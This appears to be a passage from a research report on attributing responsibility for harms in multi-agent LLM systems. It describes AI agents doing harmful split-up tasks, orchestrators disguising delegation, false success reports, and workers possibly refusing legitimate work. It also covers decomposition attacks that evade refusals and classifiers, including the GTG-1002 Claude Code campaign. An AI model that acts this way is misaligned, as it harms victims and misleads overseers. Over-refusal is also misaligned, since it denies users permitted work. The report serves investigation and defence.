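More recent methods give the model a map of how information moved through the run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks the steps that may have gone wrong, traces where each problem came from and what later agents did with it, and chooses among the candidates. In one Who&When log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported five shared films when there were six. The method followed the link from step 12 to 16 to 19, checked the comparison against the table, and found that the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*.

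Liao and colleagues' method also looks for loops, in which agents keep retrying something that isn't working. An error in a loop may never pass from one step to the next, so following the flow of information can miss it. Without the loop analysis, step accuracy on the algorithm-assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. *CoLFA* (2026) organises the log around handoffs between agents, so the model can compare what one agent passed on with what the next one did with it.

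The table shows how results on Who&When have improved. The last three rows pool all 184 logs.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three original methods (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer (2025) | 63.8% | 32.1% |
| Liao and colleagues (2026) | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The last three rows aren't directly comparable, because the methods ran on different models: AgenTracer on Qwen3-8B, the method of Liao and colleagues on GPT-4o, and DeFA on GLM-5.2. But when Deng and colleagues ran their method and seven older ones on the same models, theirs still found the exact step 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points more often than the best of the others.

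Even in the best result, the agent is wrong in more than a quarter of cases and the step is wrong in nearly half. That seems accurate enough to show an investigator where to start reading, and the simplest method, all-at-once, may work about as well for that purpose. With the model GLM-5.2, all-at-once found the exact step only 17.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all-at-once came within three steps slightly more often than DeFA.

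### Injected errors are easier to find

Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a larger benchmark with 12,326 failures. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. *Who&When Pro* created failures by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, injecting an error there and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only the injections that turned success into failure. Its labels are therefore better founded than experts' opinions, because they rest on an actual intervention.

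The benchmark is easier for every method, though. With the same model, all-at-once scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% here. One likely reason is that an injected error can be recognisable without any understanding of the run, as Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. They trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step separately. In the two agent systems whose logs include reasoning, it picked the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs.

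In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs learned to rely on this pattern and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so DeFA's score doesn't necessarily depend on the same flaw.

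The difference between injected and natural errors matters more to an investigator, because real incidents contain no injected errors. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of those agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Anyone choosing a tool for an investigation should ask for its score on natural errors.

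### Failures that arise between agents

The decisive-error definition assumes that one step by one agent went wrong. MAST, the most widely used catalogue of multi-agent failures, suggests that this is often too simple. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes it as covering 14 kinds of failure across more than 1,600 runs. Five concern how people designed or specified the system, three concern checking the work, and six are types of "inter-agent misalignment", such as withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.

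In one of MAST's examples, an agent operating a phone app doesn't tell its supervisor what format a login name must have, the supervisor doesn't ask, and the logins keep failing. Either agent could have prevented this. Under the decisive-error rule, the blame falls on whichever agent missed its chance first, which poorly describes a failure to communicate that both agents shared.

A MAST label also isn't evidence that the labelled failure caused the outcome. Cemri and colleagues found that checking failures are common even in runs that succeed, so one found in a failed run may not be why the run failed.

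Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for cases where one agent was supposed to check another. If an agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to catch such errors misses it, they blame the checker in their benchmark, TraceElephant, because the failure was still recoverable until then. Under Who&When's rule, the agent that invented the fact would be to blame, because correcting that earlier step would also have led to success.

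Because the two benchmarks use different rules, the same answer can be right on one and wrong on the other. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Broke the System?* that models often attribute failures to agents in late checking or retrieval roles, where earlier mistakes first become visible. These answers are wrong by Who&When's labels, but some would count as correct under TraceElephant's rule. TraceElephant's rule makes sense for a developer, who may find it easier to fix one checker than every agent upstream. It would be a bad rule for misconduct, because an orchestrator could shift the blame for a harmful plan by adding a weak checker at the end.

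TraceElephant also shows that attributing a failure depends on how complete the joint record is. It records everything each agent received and produced in 220 failures, whereas Who&When records only outputs. With full records, the best method that only read them identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these rates fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of Who&When's failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone. Even with full records, their experts agreed only moderately about the step before discussing it, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

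Other methods allow several culprits. In *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a model first goes through a list of error types based on MAST, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements". For each type, it decides whether the whole run supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. It then looks for the agents involved and can name more than one. This helped most with errors that are visible only across several agents' steps. *POIROT* (2026) also predicts a set of faulty components, and counts an answer as correct only if the whole set matches.

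Finding several culprits is much harder than finding one. VerifyMAS has an F1 score of only about 5–12% for naming the right agent together with the right type of error. F1 penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. For naming agents alone, VerifyMAS scores around 40–60% on the Aegis benchmark, but Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run scores 49.2% on that measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, blaming everyone was right 1.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 20.7% of the time.

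### Scoring the refund case

The refund case shows where the search for a single culprit breaks down. The harm is that the company refuses valid claims from customers it chose because they were unlikely to complain. This requires the orchestrator's plan, Worker A's ranking, and at least one of the two senders:

harm = orchestrator and A and (C1 or C2)

Worker B is not among the causes, because a standard letter already existed. C1 and C2 can each do the other's work, so removing one agent at a time would make neither look like a cause. The decisive-error rule would identify only the orchestrator, whose step came first.

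*Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, measures an agent's responsibility by how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If the smallest such number is *k*, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*). In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before a single vote could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

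In the refund case, the orchestrator and Worker A each score 1, because removing either one prevents the harm. C1 makes a difference only if C2 is removed. That is one change, so C1 scores 1/2, and C2 scores 1/2 for the same reason. B makes no difference under any combination of changes, so it scores 0.

These scores don't add up to a fixed total. When an investigator needs shares of a whole, the usual method is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. It is calculated by adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's share of the harm is the fraction of those orders in which the harm becomes possible when that agent is added.

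B never completes the set, so only the 24 orders of the other four agents need counting. The orchestrator completes the set if it arrives after Worker A and at least one sender. This happens in the 6 orders where it arrives last and the 4 where it arrives third, after A and one sender, so its share is 10/24, or 5/12. Worker A is in the same position, so its share is also 5/12. C1 completes the set only when it arrives third, after the orchestrator and A, which happens in 2 orders, so its share is 1/12. C2's share is also 1/12, for the same reason.

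| Agent | Other changes required (*k*) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 0 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Worker A | 0 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Worker B | none would work | 0 | 0 |
| Worker C1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Worker C2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The degree of responsibility is the better guide to prevention, because a score of 1 means that stopping that agent alone would have prevented the harm. The Shapley value is useful when people have to divide something, such as the cost of compensation among the companies that ran the agents. But it can be the same in very different situations. Each of *n* agents gets a share of 1/*n* both when any one of them would have been enough to cause the harm and when the harm required all of them. The degree of responsibility is 1/*n* in the first situation and 1 in the second.

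Both measures give an agent a lower score when other agents can do the same job. If the orchestrator had started ten senders instead of two, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley share of 1/660. An orchestrator could therefore make every sender look unimportant by starting more of them. An investigator can avoid this by also scoring interchangeable agents as a group. Removing all the senders together prevents the harm, so the group has a degree of responsibility of 1, and its Shapley share is 1/3 however many senders it contains.

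The scores also depend on how the investigator defines the harm. If the harm is that the company refused any valid claims, regardless of which customers made them, the ranking made no difference. Worker A's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 0, and the orchestrator's Shapley share rises to 2/3. The investigator should therefore settle the definition in writing before calculating anything.

Nor do these numbers measure fault, since they ignore what each agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately to take that into account.

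### Agents that act many times

The refund calculation treats each agent as having made one choice. Real agents take hundreds of steps, see only part of what is going on, and respond to one another. Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic have studied how to assign responsibility in this setting.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares ways of dividing up the loss when a team performs worse than it could have. The Shapley value always assigns the whole loss, but an agent that improves its own behaviour can end up with a larger share of it. The Banzhaf index, a similar measure from the study of voting power, can assign agents too much blame. The paper's own method avoids both problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned. None of the methods it compares is best in every respect, so whoever divides up a harm has to decide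 which defect is most tolerable.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with single outcomes. Its title refers to a standard mathematical model of agents that act together over time with incomplete information. The paper argues that common definitions of a cause can give strange answers in this model because they neglect how one agent's actions depend on another's. It also argues that a measure of responsibility should consider how many causes an agent took part in and whether the agent could manipulate its own score.

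The second point applies to the formula 1/(1 + *k*). Suppose one agent sends the same batch of refusals twice. If the investigator scores each step separately, each sending gets only 1/2 because neither was necessary, so the agent looks less responsible than if it had sent the batch once. Scoring all the agent's actions together avoids this.

### Replay with random models

All these scores require knowing what would have happened otherwise. The description of the refund case includes this information. In a real case, the best evidence comes from counterfactual replay, which means restoring a recorded run at some point, changing one thing and letting the agents continue.

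Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and a single rerun proves little. Suppose an investigator restores the refund run just before the orchestrator reads Worker A's ranking. The investigator continues it 50 times with the ranking and 50 times with the same customers in random order. The harm occurs in 40 of the runs with the ranking and in 10 without it, perhaps because the orchestrator sometimes makes a ranking of its own. The estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Its standard error is

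√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.08

so the true effect is probably between about 0.44 and 0.76.

We can also use these figures to assess the original run. The harm occurs in about 80 of every 100 runs with the ranking and in only 20 of 100 without it, so the ranking was unnecessary in at most 20 of the 80 harmful runs with the ranking. If these rates are accurate and the replay is faithful, the chance that the ranking was necessary in the original run is at least 60 in 80, or 75%.

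Small effects take many more runs to detect. If the harm occurred in 55% of runs with a step and 45% of runs without it, the standard error with 50 runs of each kind would be about as large as the difference. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the difference would take about 800 runs of each kind.

Randomness also affects the automatic search for decisive errors. As described in the paper, AgenTracer reruns a failed task with a correction at each step in turn and stops at the first success. Suppose the task would succeed one time in five without any correction. If ten corrections make no real difference, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds anyway is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The system would then label the step corrected in that rerun as the decisive error. Comparing several corrected reruns with several uncorrected ones avoids this problem but requires more computation.

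Redundancy is also a problem for replay, so an investigator who suspects that agents could substitute for each other has to remove them together. Other agents may also adapt, for example if the orchestrator notices that C1 is missing and starts a replacement. The investigator can let the others respond, which shows what would have happened without C1, or hold their actions fixed, which isolates what C1 contributed. The two methods can give different answers, so the report should state which one was used.

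Restoring a run faithfully is also hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a fixed script in place of a model and an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

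Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour to run an unedited replay and report how closely it matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice, since the final score in their test was the same every time. An exact match may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers, but the investigator can still check whether unedited reruns usually produce the harm. If only 2 in 50 do, either the original outcome was a fluke or the restoration is missing something.

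The investigator must also decide what to restore besides the agents' contexts. Deleting the ranking from the orchestrator's context achieves little if the file is still on a shared disk. Work left by earlier agents can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each began from a clean copy of the code and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes.

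Replay has so far added little to the accuracy of automatic attribution. When Chen and colleagues let a method rerun the system to check its initial results, its accuracy in identifying the responsible step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The method selected which steps to test by reading the record, so it may not have tested the right ones. Replay seems most useful once an investigator has a specific claim to test. A replay that changes what an agent believes, rather than what it did or received, tests intent.

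### Harm without a failed task

The benchmarks in this section all contain tasks that agents failed, but many harms that call for investigation happen when agents succeed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did damage because the agents carried it out well, and the refund agents did exactly what the company asked by cutting payouts.

The decisive error is undefined in such a case, because there is no failure to turn into success. Replacing "the task failed" with "the harm occurred" fixes only part of the definition, which also relies on the idea of correcting a step. In a failed task, correcting a step means doing it properly, but Worker A already did its job properly, and a more accurate ranking would make the harm worse. The investigator has to specify some other change, such as a refusal, a question to the orchestrator or a ranking in random order, and the result may depend on which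 one they choose.

A model that has learned to look for mistakes could be misleading here. In the refund run, the steps that look most like mistakes are Worker B's unneeded letter and the duplicated sending. Worker B had no effect on the harm, and the senders have the lowest scores of the agents that contributed to it. The harm could not have happened without the plan and the ranking, but they look like competent work. The accuracy figures for Who&When and its successors therefore don't carry over to harms of this kind.

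## Establish what each agent knew when the goal was split up

C1 and C2, the two senders in the refund case, have the same causal scores. An investigator might still judge them differently if C1 could see that it was refusing valid claims and C2 could not. To find out, the investigator has to work out from the joint record what information each agent had when it acted.

### Grading each worker

The investigator first lists what each worker's context contained before each action that contributed to the harm. A worker's context consists of its standing instructions, its assignment, the files it opened, the results its tools returned and any messages it read from other agents. The investigator checks the context before each action because a worker may learn the goal only after it has sent half the letters, and software that condenses a long context may delete a statement the worker read earlier.

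Next, the investigator marks every place where someone stated the overall goal. The stated goal is often milder than the harm. The company told the orchestrator to cut refund payouts, and a worker that read that instruction still wouldn't know the company was refusing valid claims. The investigator should write down the harmful part of the goal and search for that.

Each worker then gets one of four grades.

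| Grade | What the worker had before it acted |
|---|---|
| Told | A statement of the harmful goal |
| Plain to see | Enough facts to work out the goal without asking anyone |
| Could have asked | A reason to ask, and a way of asking that would probably have revealed the goal |
| Could not know | None of these |

"Could have asked" is the hardest grade to establish. The worker meets it if it could have opened a file containing the answer, but not if it could only have asked an orchestrator that would have lied. Counterfactual replay can help, because the investigator can insert the question and see how the orchestrator usually answers.

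Workers may also have received a false explanation of their task's purpose. The investigator should record the explanation and who wrote it, then judge each worker on whether the rest of its context contradicted that explanation.

The grades describe the information available to a worker, which may differ from what the worker concluded from it. If a worker wrote in its chain of thought that the company was cheating these customers, it had worked out the goal, regardless of how a reviewer grades the evidence. The lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that the worker hadn't worked it out. Whether the worker intended the harm has to be tested separately.

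Suppose the refund company's logs show the following.

| Agent | What its context contained | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Customer histories, and a request to rank customers by how unlikely they are to complain | Could have asked |
| Worker B | A request for a polite letter refusing a refund | Could not know |
| Worker C1 | The letter, the ranking with its complaint scores, and claim files marked "valid" | Plain to see |
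| Worker C2 | The letter, and a list of names and addresses | Could not know |

Worker A's request is odd enough to justify asking the orchestrator about it, and the grade holds only if A could send that message. If the orchestrator answers "to plan telephone staffing" in nearly every replay, the grade drops to "could not know", and C1 would be the only worker that could see the scheme.

### A blinded check

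People who know how a story ended tend to see warning signs throughout. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that readers who knew the outcome of a historical episode rated it as more predictable than readers who didn't. An investigator grading workers after a scandal is prone to the same bias. One way to avoid this is to have someone who doesn't know the outcome make the same assessment.

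The investigator prepares a packet for each worker containing only what that worker had in its context, with nothing about the outcome. The investigator also mixes in packets from similar but ordinary jobs, so that reviewers can't assume every packet comes from an incident. Reviewers write down what they think the job is for, whether it looks harmful, and what they would want to ask. Other reviewers read the joined record and answer the same questions.

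Suppose 2 of 20 reviewers call Worker A's packet harmful, compared with 1 of 20 for the ordinary packets and 18 of 20 for the joined record. The gap of 80 percentage points between Worker A's packet and the joined record means that the information needed to recognise the harm was spread over several agents, and that per-instance oversight of Worker A would almost certainly have missed the harm. Sensible engineering produces the same gap, so it doesn't show that anyone spread the information on purpose. The investigator should also report each worker separately, since an average could hide a worker such as C1 if its packet alarmed reviewers as much as the joined record did. If even the joined record looks harmless, either pieces are missing or the harm depended on facts that no agent had.

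The contents of the joined record matter. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer. The users' instructions were harmless, but the environment contained a danger, such as a malicious script attached to an email. The researchers picked 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone but carried out under an orchestrator. When they reran the tasks with the user's original instruction, the model did the harmful thing in 27.9% of them. The figure was 79.1% when they instead gave it all of the orchestrator's subtasks in one sequence, and 86.1% when they had it guess the user's instruction from the subtasks and then work from its guess.

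Combining the assignments was therefore not enough to restore what the original sentence had conveyed. The 43 tasks were the ones with the sharpest contrast, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Even so, it would help an investigator to have reviewers assess three packets: one worker's context, all the workers' contexts together, and the complete record including the orchestrator's context. If reviewers recognise the harm only in the complete record, the orchestrator did not pass on the information that reveals it.

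### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. It calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

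The human operators knew the goal. They chose the targets and built the software framework in which Claude acted as orchestrator, breaking each attack into technical tasks for other instances of Claude. Anthropic writes that each task looked legitimate in isolation, and that the instances did not have access to the wider malicious context. The operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing.

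Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage. The share of the work each did is a poor guide to what each knew, because the few minutes of human review included the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal.

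The individual tasks did not reveal the campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the attack was sustained, and then took ten days to map the operation. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. Anderson treats the case as a clear example of monitoring that failed because the attackers had split up the work. That is fair of the early stages, but Anthropic later caught the campaign from its overall pattern.

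CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company shares these privately. He also said that people had done the hardest part, which was building the framework. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use an American company's closely watched model, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed to the low success rate and thought Claude's tendency to report successes it hadn't achieved might explain it.

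TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes another sceptic, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time. Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not how often it complied. But high compliance wouldn't be surprising, given how models respond to split-up tasks in experiments.

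The most damaging criticism for attribution came from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. She noted that nobody outside could tell how the chains of agents operated or how often humans stepped in, and she wanted to see details such as the prompts. Without the prompts, nobody outside Anthropic can judge how much each instance knew. The published report suggests that this varied a good deal. An instance that checked whether one password worked probably could not know the goal. Other instances sorted a technology company's stolen data by its intelligence value and created a hidden account for getting back in. A legitimate tester might create such an account to show that it is possible, but ranking a client's secrets by their value to a spy is much harder to reconcile with the cover story. Anthropic's statement that the instances lacked the wider context does not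 seem to hold for all of them.

### Experiments with split-up requests

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that pairing Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time. When the task was split but one model did all the parts, Llama succeeded 3.3% of the time and Opus never did. Splitting alone achieved little because one part was still harmful, and Opus wouldn't do it. In the successful pair, Opus saw only the innocent parts, so it would get the grade "could not know", and no amount of refusal training would have changed that.

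Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They generated thousands of dangerous biology questions and kept 50 that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. A weak model then broke each question into milder ones, put those to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested actions instead of questions in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful office tasks, such as tampering with audit records. A separate model split each task into an average of six subtasks. The agent did these one at a time, starting each with a blank history, as if they came from unrelated users.

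| Model | Measure | Whole request | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Brown and colleagues) | Correct answers | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Brown and colleagues) | Correct answers | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3-mini (Brown and colleagues) | Correct answers | 77.7% | 81.2% |
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (Kothamasu and colleagues) | Harmful task completed | 2.8% at most | 42.7–68.3% |
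| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Kothamasu and colleagues) | Harmful task completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The jump for GPT-5 exaggerates the benefit to an attacker. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% because it refused, and the weak model could have beaten that score by guessing, since the questions are multiple choice. Splitting the questions hardly helped with o3-mini, which answered most of them when asked directly. We'd expect this if splitting works mainly by preventing refusals.

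DecompBench shows this more directly. Its six agents refused 88.3–96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5–16.6% of the split ones, even though a split task counted as refused if the agent refused any subtask. When a split attack failed, the agent had usually made a mistake carrying it out. In 2024, Jones and colleagues had needed a second model with weaker safeguards, but in DecompBench one well-guarded model did every subtask because none looked harmful enough to refuse.

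Kothamasu and colleagues also ran roughly half of a blinded check. They showed three safety classifiers the subtasks without the parent task or neighbouring subtasks, and the classifiers judged about 97% of them benign. Human reviewers agreed with the classifiers on at least 94% of a sample. Even so, if a classifier flags 3% of subtasks at random, about 17% of six-part tasks will contain at least one flag (1 − 0.97⁶). An investigator with fifty workers should expect a few suspicious-looking subtasks even in an innocent project, which is another reason to include ordinary jobs for comparison.

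In these experiments, an attacker splits the goal. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave 49 harmful tasks to an orchestrator, which could refuse or pass an instruction to a worker that saw only that instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks alone and 77.6% as a pair, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1%.

Some of the increases are hard to interpret. The orchestrators' prompts, unlike the single agents', put them under pressure to perform, and without that pressure DeepSeek's figure fell to 46.9%. The score also counts a worker as fully executing its instruction even if the orchestrator had already removed the harmful part. GPT-5 passed on a harmful instruction in only 2% of tasks, yet its workers "fully executed" 36.7%, so some of that work was presumably harmless. Ying and colleagues also tested a version with tools, which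 gives better evidence because they counted malicious tool calls. The worker made one in 65.3% of tasks with DeepSeek, 34.7% with GPT-5 and none with Claude.

### Three legal analogies

Courts have long dealt with people who knew only part of a plan. Their doctrines were made for humans and companies, so they can't settle questions about AI agents, but they are a useful test of whether the grades measure something that matters.

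The oldest is innocent agency, under which someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime counts as having committed it. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave some to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child knew about the poison and she had not planned to involve the child. The doctrine fits workers graded "could not know" very well, and it directs attention to whoever held the goal. But it requires a guilty mind somewhere. There isn't one when ordinary actions combine into an accident, and when the orchestrator is itself a model, the investigator still has to establish whether it had one.

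Wilful blindness is much narrower than "could have asked". In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Worker A, which just did the ranking, met neither condition. A worker that wrote in its chain of thought that the job looked like fraud, then chose not to open the file that would have confirmed it, would come close to wilful blindness. So the "could have asked" grade should count as a missed opportunity unless the trajectory contains evidence of avoidance.

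The closest legal analogy to joint misbehaviour is collective knowledge. On 31 occasions, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques for smaller sums. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew one facet of the reporting requirement, the bank knew them all. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), reasoning that a company should not escape its duties by dividing up its knowledge.

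Treating the joined record as the group's knowledge in the same way invites the standard criticism that adding up fragments of knowledge does not make a guilty mind. If three employees each know one harmless fact, no one has decided to do anything wrong. Another federal appeals court took this view in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), refusing to let the government pool employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. Even the 1987 court did not base wilfulness on pooled knowledge alone, but also pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

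The criticism seems right, especially for agents that had no way to share information. A combined record that alarms every reviewer shows what the group's information added up to, and perhaps what a careful deployer could have noticed, but it can't show that anything in the group aimed at the harm. Before appealing to collective knowledge, an investigator should check whether all the fragments ever appeared in a single context. In the refund case they did, because the orchestrator wrote the assignments and received the results, so there is no need to combine what separate agents knew.

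### Whether workers should know the purpose

If agents refuse harmful tasks mainly when they can see the whole task, telling worker agents the purpose of a job should help. The most direct evidence is the 43 desktop tasks, in which the same model did far less harm when given the user's instruction than when given the subtasks. The purpose probably has to come at the start, because Ding and colleagues found that when Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and rarely reconsidered later.

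General warnings are a weak substitute. When Ying and colleagues added a safety prompt to the workers, GPT-5's refusal rate did not change and DeepSeek's rose only from 8.2% to 12.2%. They suggest that a worker treats the orchestrator's instruction as authoritative and lets it override the prompt. Another possible explanation is that a worker told to decline harmful requests can't tell when it has received one, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Warning the orchestrator that it would be held responsible for its workers' actions cut DeepSeek's full executions from 77.6% to 22.4%. GPT-5's full executions rose from 18 to 26 out of 49 tasks, which Ying and colleagues read as a sign of better-disguised delegation, though a change that size could easily be chance.

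Telling workers more reduces the privacy and containment that separate contexts provide, and suspicious workers refuse harmless jobs. One defence that Ding and colleagues tested, MirrorGuard, checks each step against the screen and the agent's reasoning. On one small model, it cut harmful outcomes from 100% to 24% in a set of 50 difficult tasks, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

Claude's good results in the delegation experiment may have a similar drawback. When workers had tools, the orchestrator delegated 33 of the 49 tasks, and the judge rated all 33 instructions as cleaned of harmful intent. The worker refused 32 of them. It may have been justifiably cautious about instructions that were less clean than they looked, or it may have been turning down legitimate work because it couldn't see what the work was for. The test included no harmless tasks, so the results can't show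 which explanation is right.

A worker could instead ask for the purpose only when something looks odd. This exposes less information, but it takes time and depends on an honest answer, and the GTG-1002 operators would have had a false one ready. The orchestrator could also delegate in larger pieces. Ding and colleagues tested this on 80 risky tasks. The orchestrator refused 15 when it had to describe the whole job in a single assignment, compared with 5 when it gave out two steps at a time. The workers refused one or two either way. Writing out the full plan seems to have made the orchestrator notice the danger, and it required disclosing nothing beyond the job itself.

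The best compromise is probably to decide whether to tell a worker the purpose based on what the worker can do. A worker that only reads files and returns a summary usually doesn't need to know the purpose. One that sends letters, moves money or deletes records should get a one-sentence explanation of what the action is for and a way to question it. In the refund case, C1 and C2 would have been entitled to a statement that someone had assessed the claims and found them invalid. The orchestrator could still have lied, but C1 had the claim files to check the statement against, and the joint record would include the lie, its sender and the time it was sent.

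## Test whether anyone intended the outcome

In the refund case, Worker C1 sent the refusals even though its context contained claim files marked "valid". It could see the harm but may not have intended it, just as a dentist knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't drill in order to hurt. Asking the agent why it acted isn't enough to establish intent, because a language model can produce a plausible motive for almost any action. Investigators need a definition of intent that they can use to make predictions, and a way to check those predictions.

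### A definition that makes predictions

An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) puts this idea into mathematical form. The paper describes an agent by the probability it assigns to each possible situation, the value it places on each result, and the other actions it could have taken. It then holds an outcome fixed at whatever the chosen action would have produced and checks whether some other action becomes at least as good. If one does, affecting that outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting.

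Suppose the refund orchestrator cares only about the company's money. Refusing the quiet customers' valid claims saves $100,000. Sending the refusal letters costs $1,000 in computing, and the letters cost the company another $20,000 in lost trust.

| What will happen regardless | Value of sending | Value of doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | $79,000 | $0 | Send |
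| The valid claims go unpaid | $79,000 | $100,000 | Do nothing |
| Customers lose trust | $79,000 | −$20,000 | Send |

If the claims were going to stay unpaid anyway, the orchestrator would have no reason to send the letters, so it intends the claims to stay unpaid. It would still send the letters if customers were going to lose trust anyway, so it doesn't intend the loss of trust.

An agent may have two reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. If the orchestrator also gained enough from closing claims quickly, guaranteeing the savings alone would not change its choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that would change the choice if all of them were guaranteed, and count the agent as intending each outcome in the set. Their definition also covers failed attempts, since the agent only has to think the outcome possible and prefer it to the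 action's other possible results.

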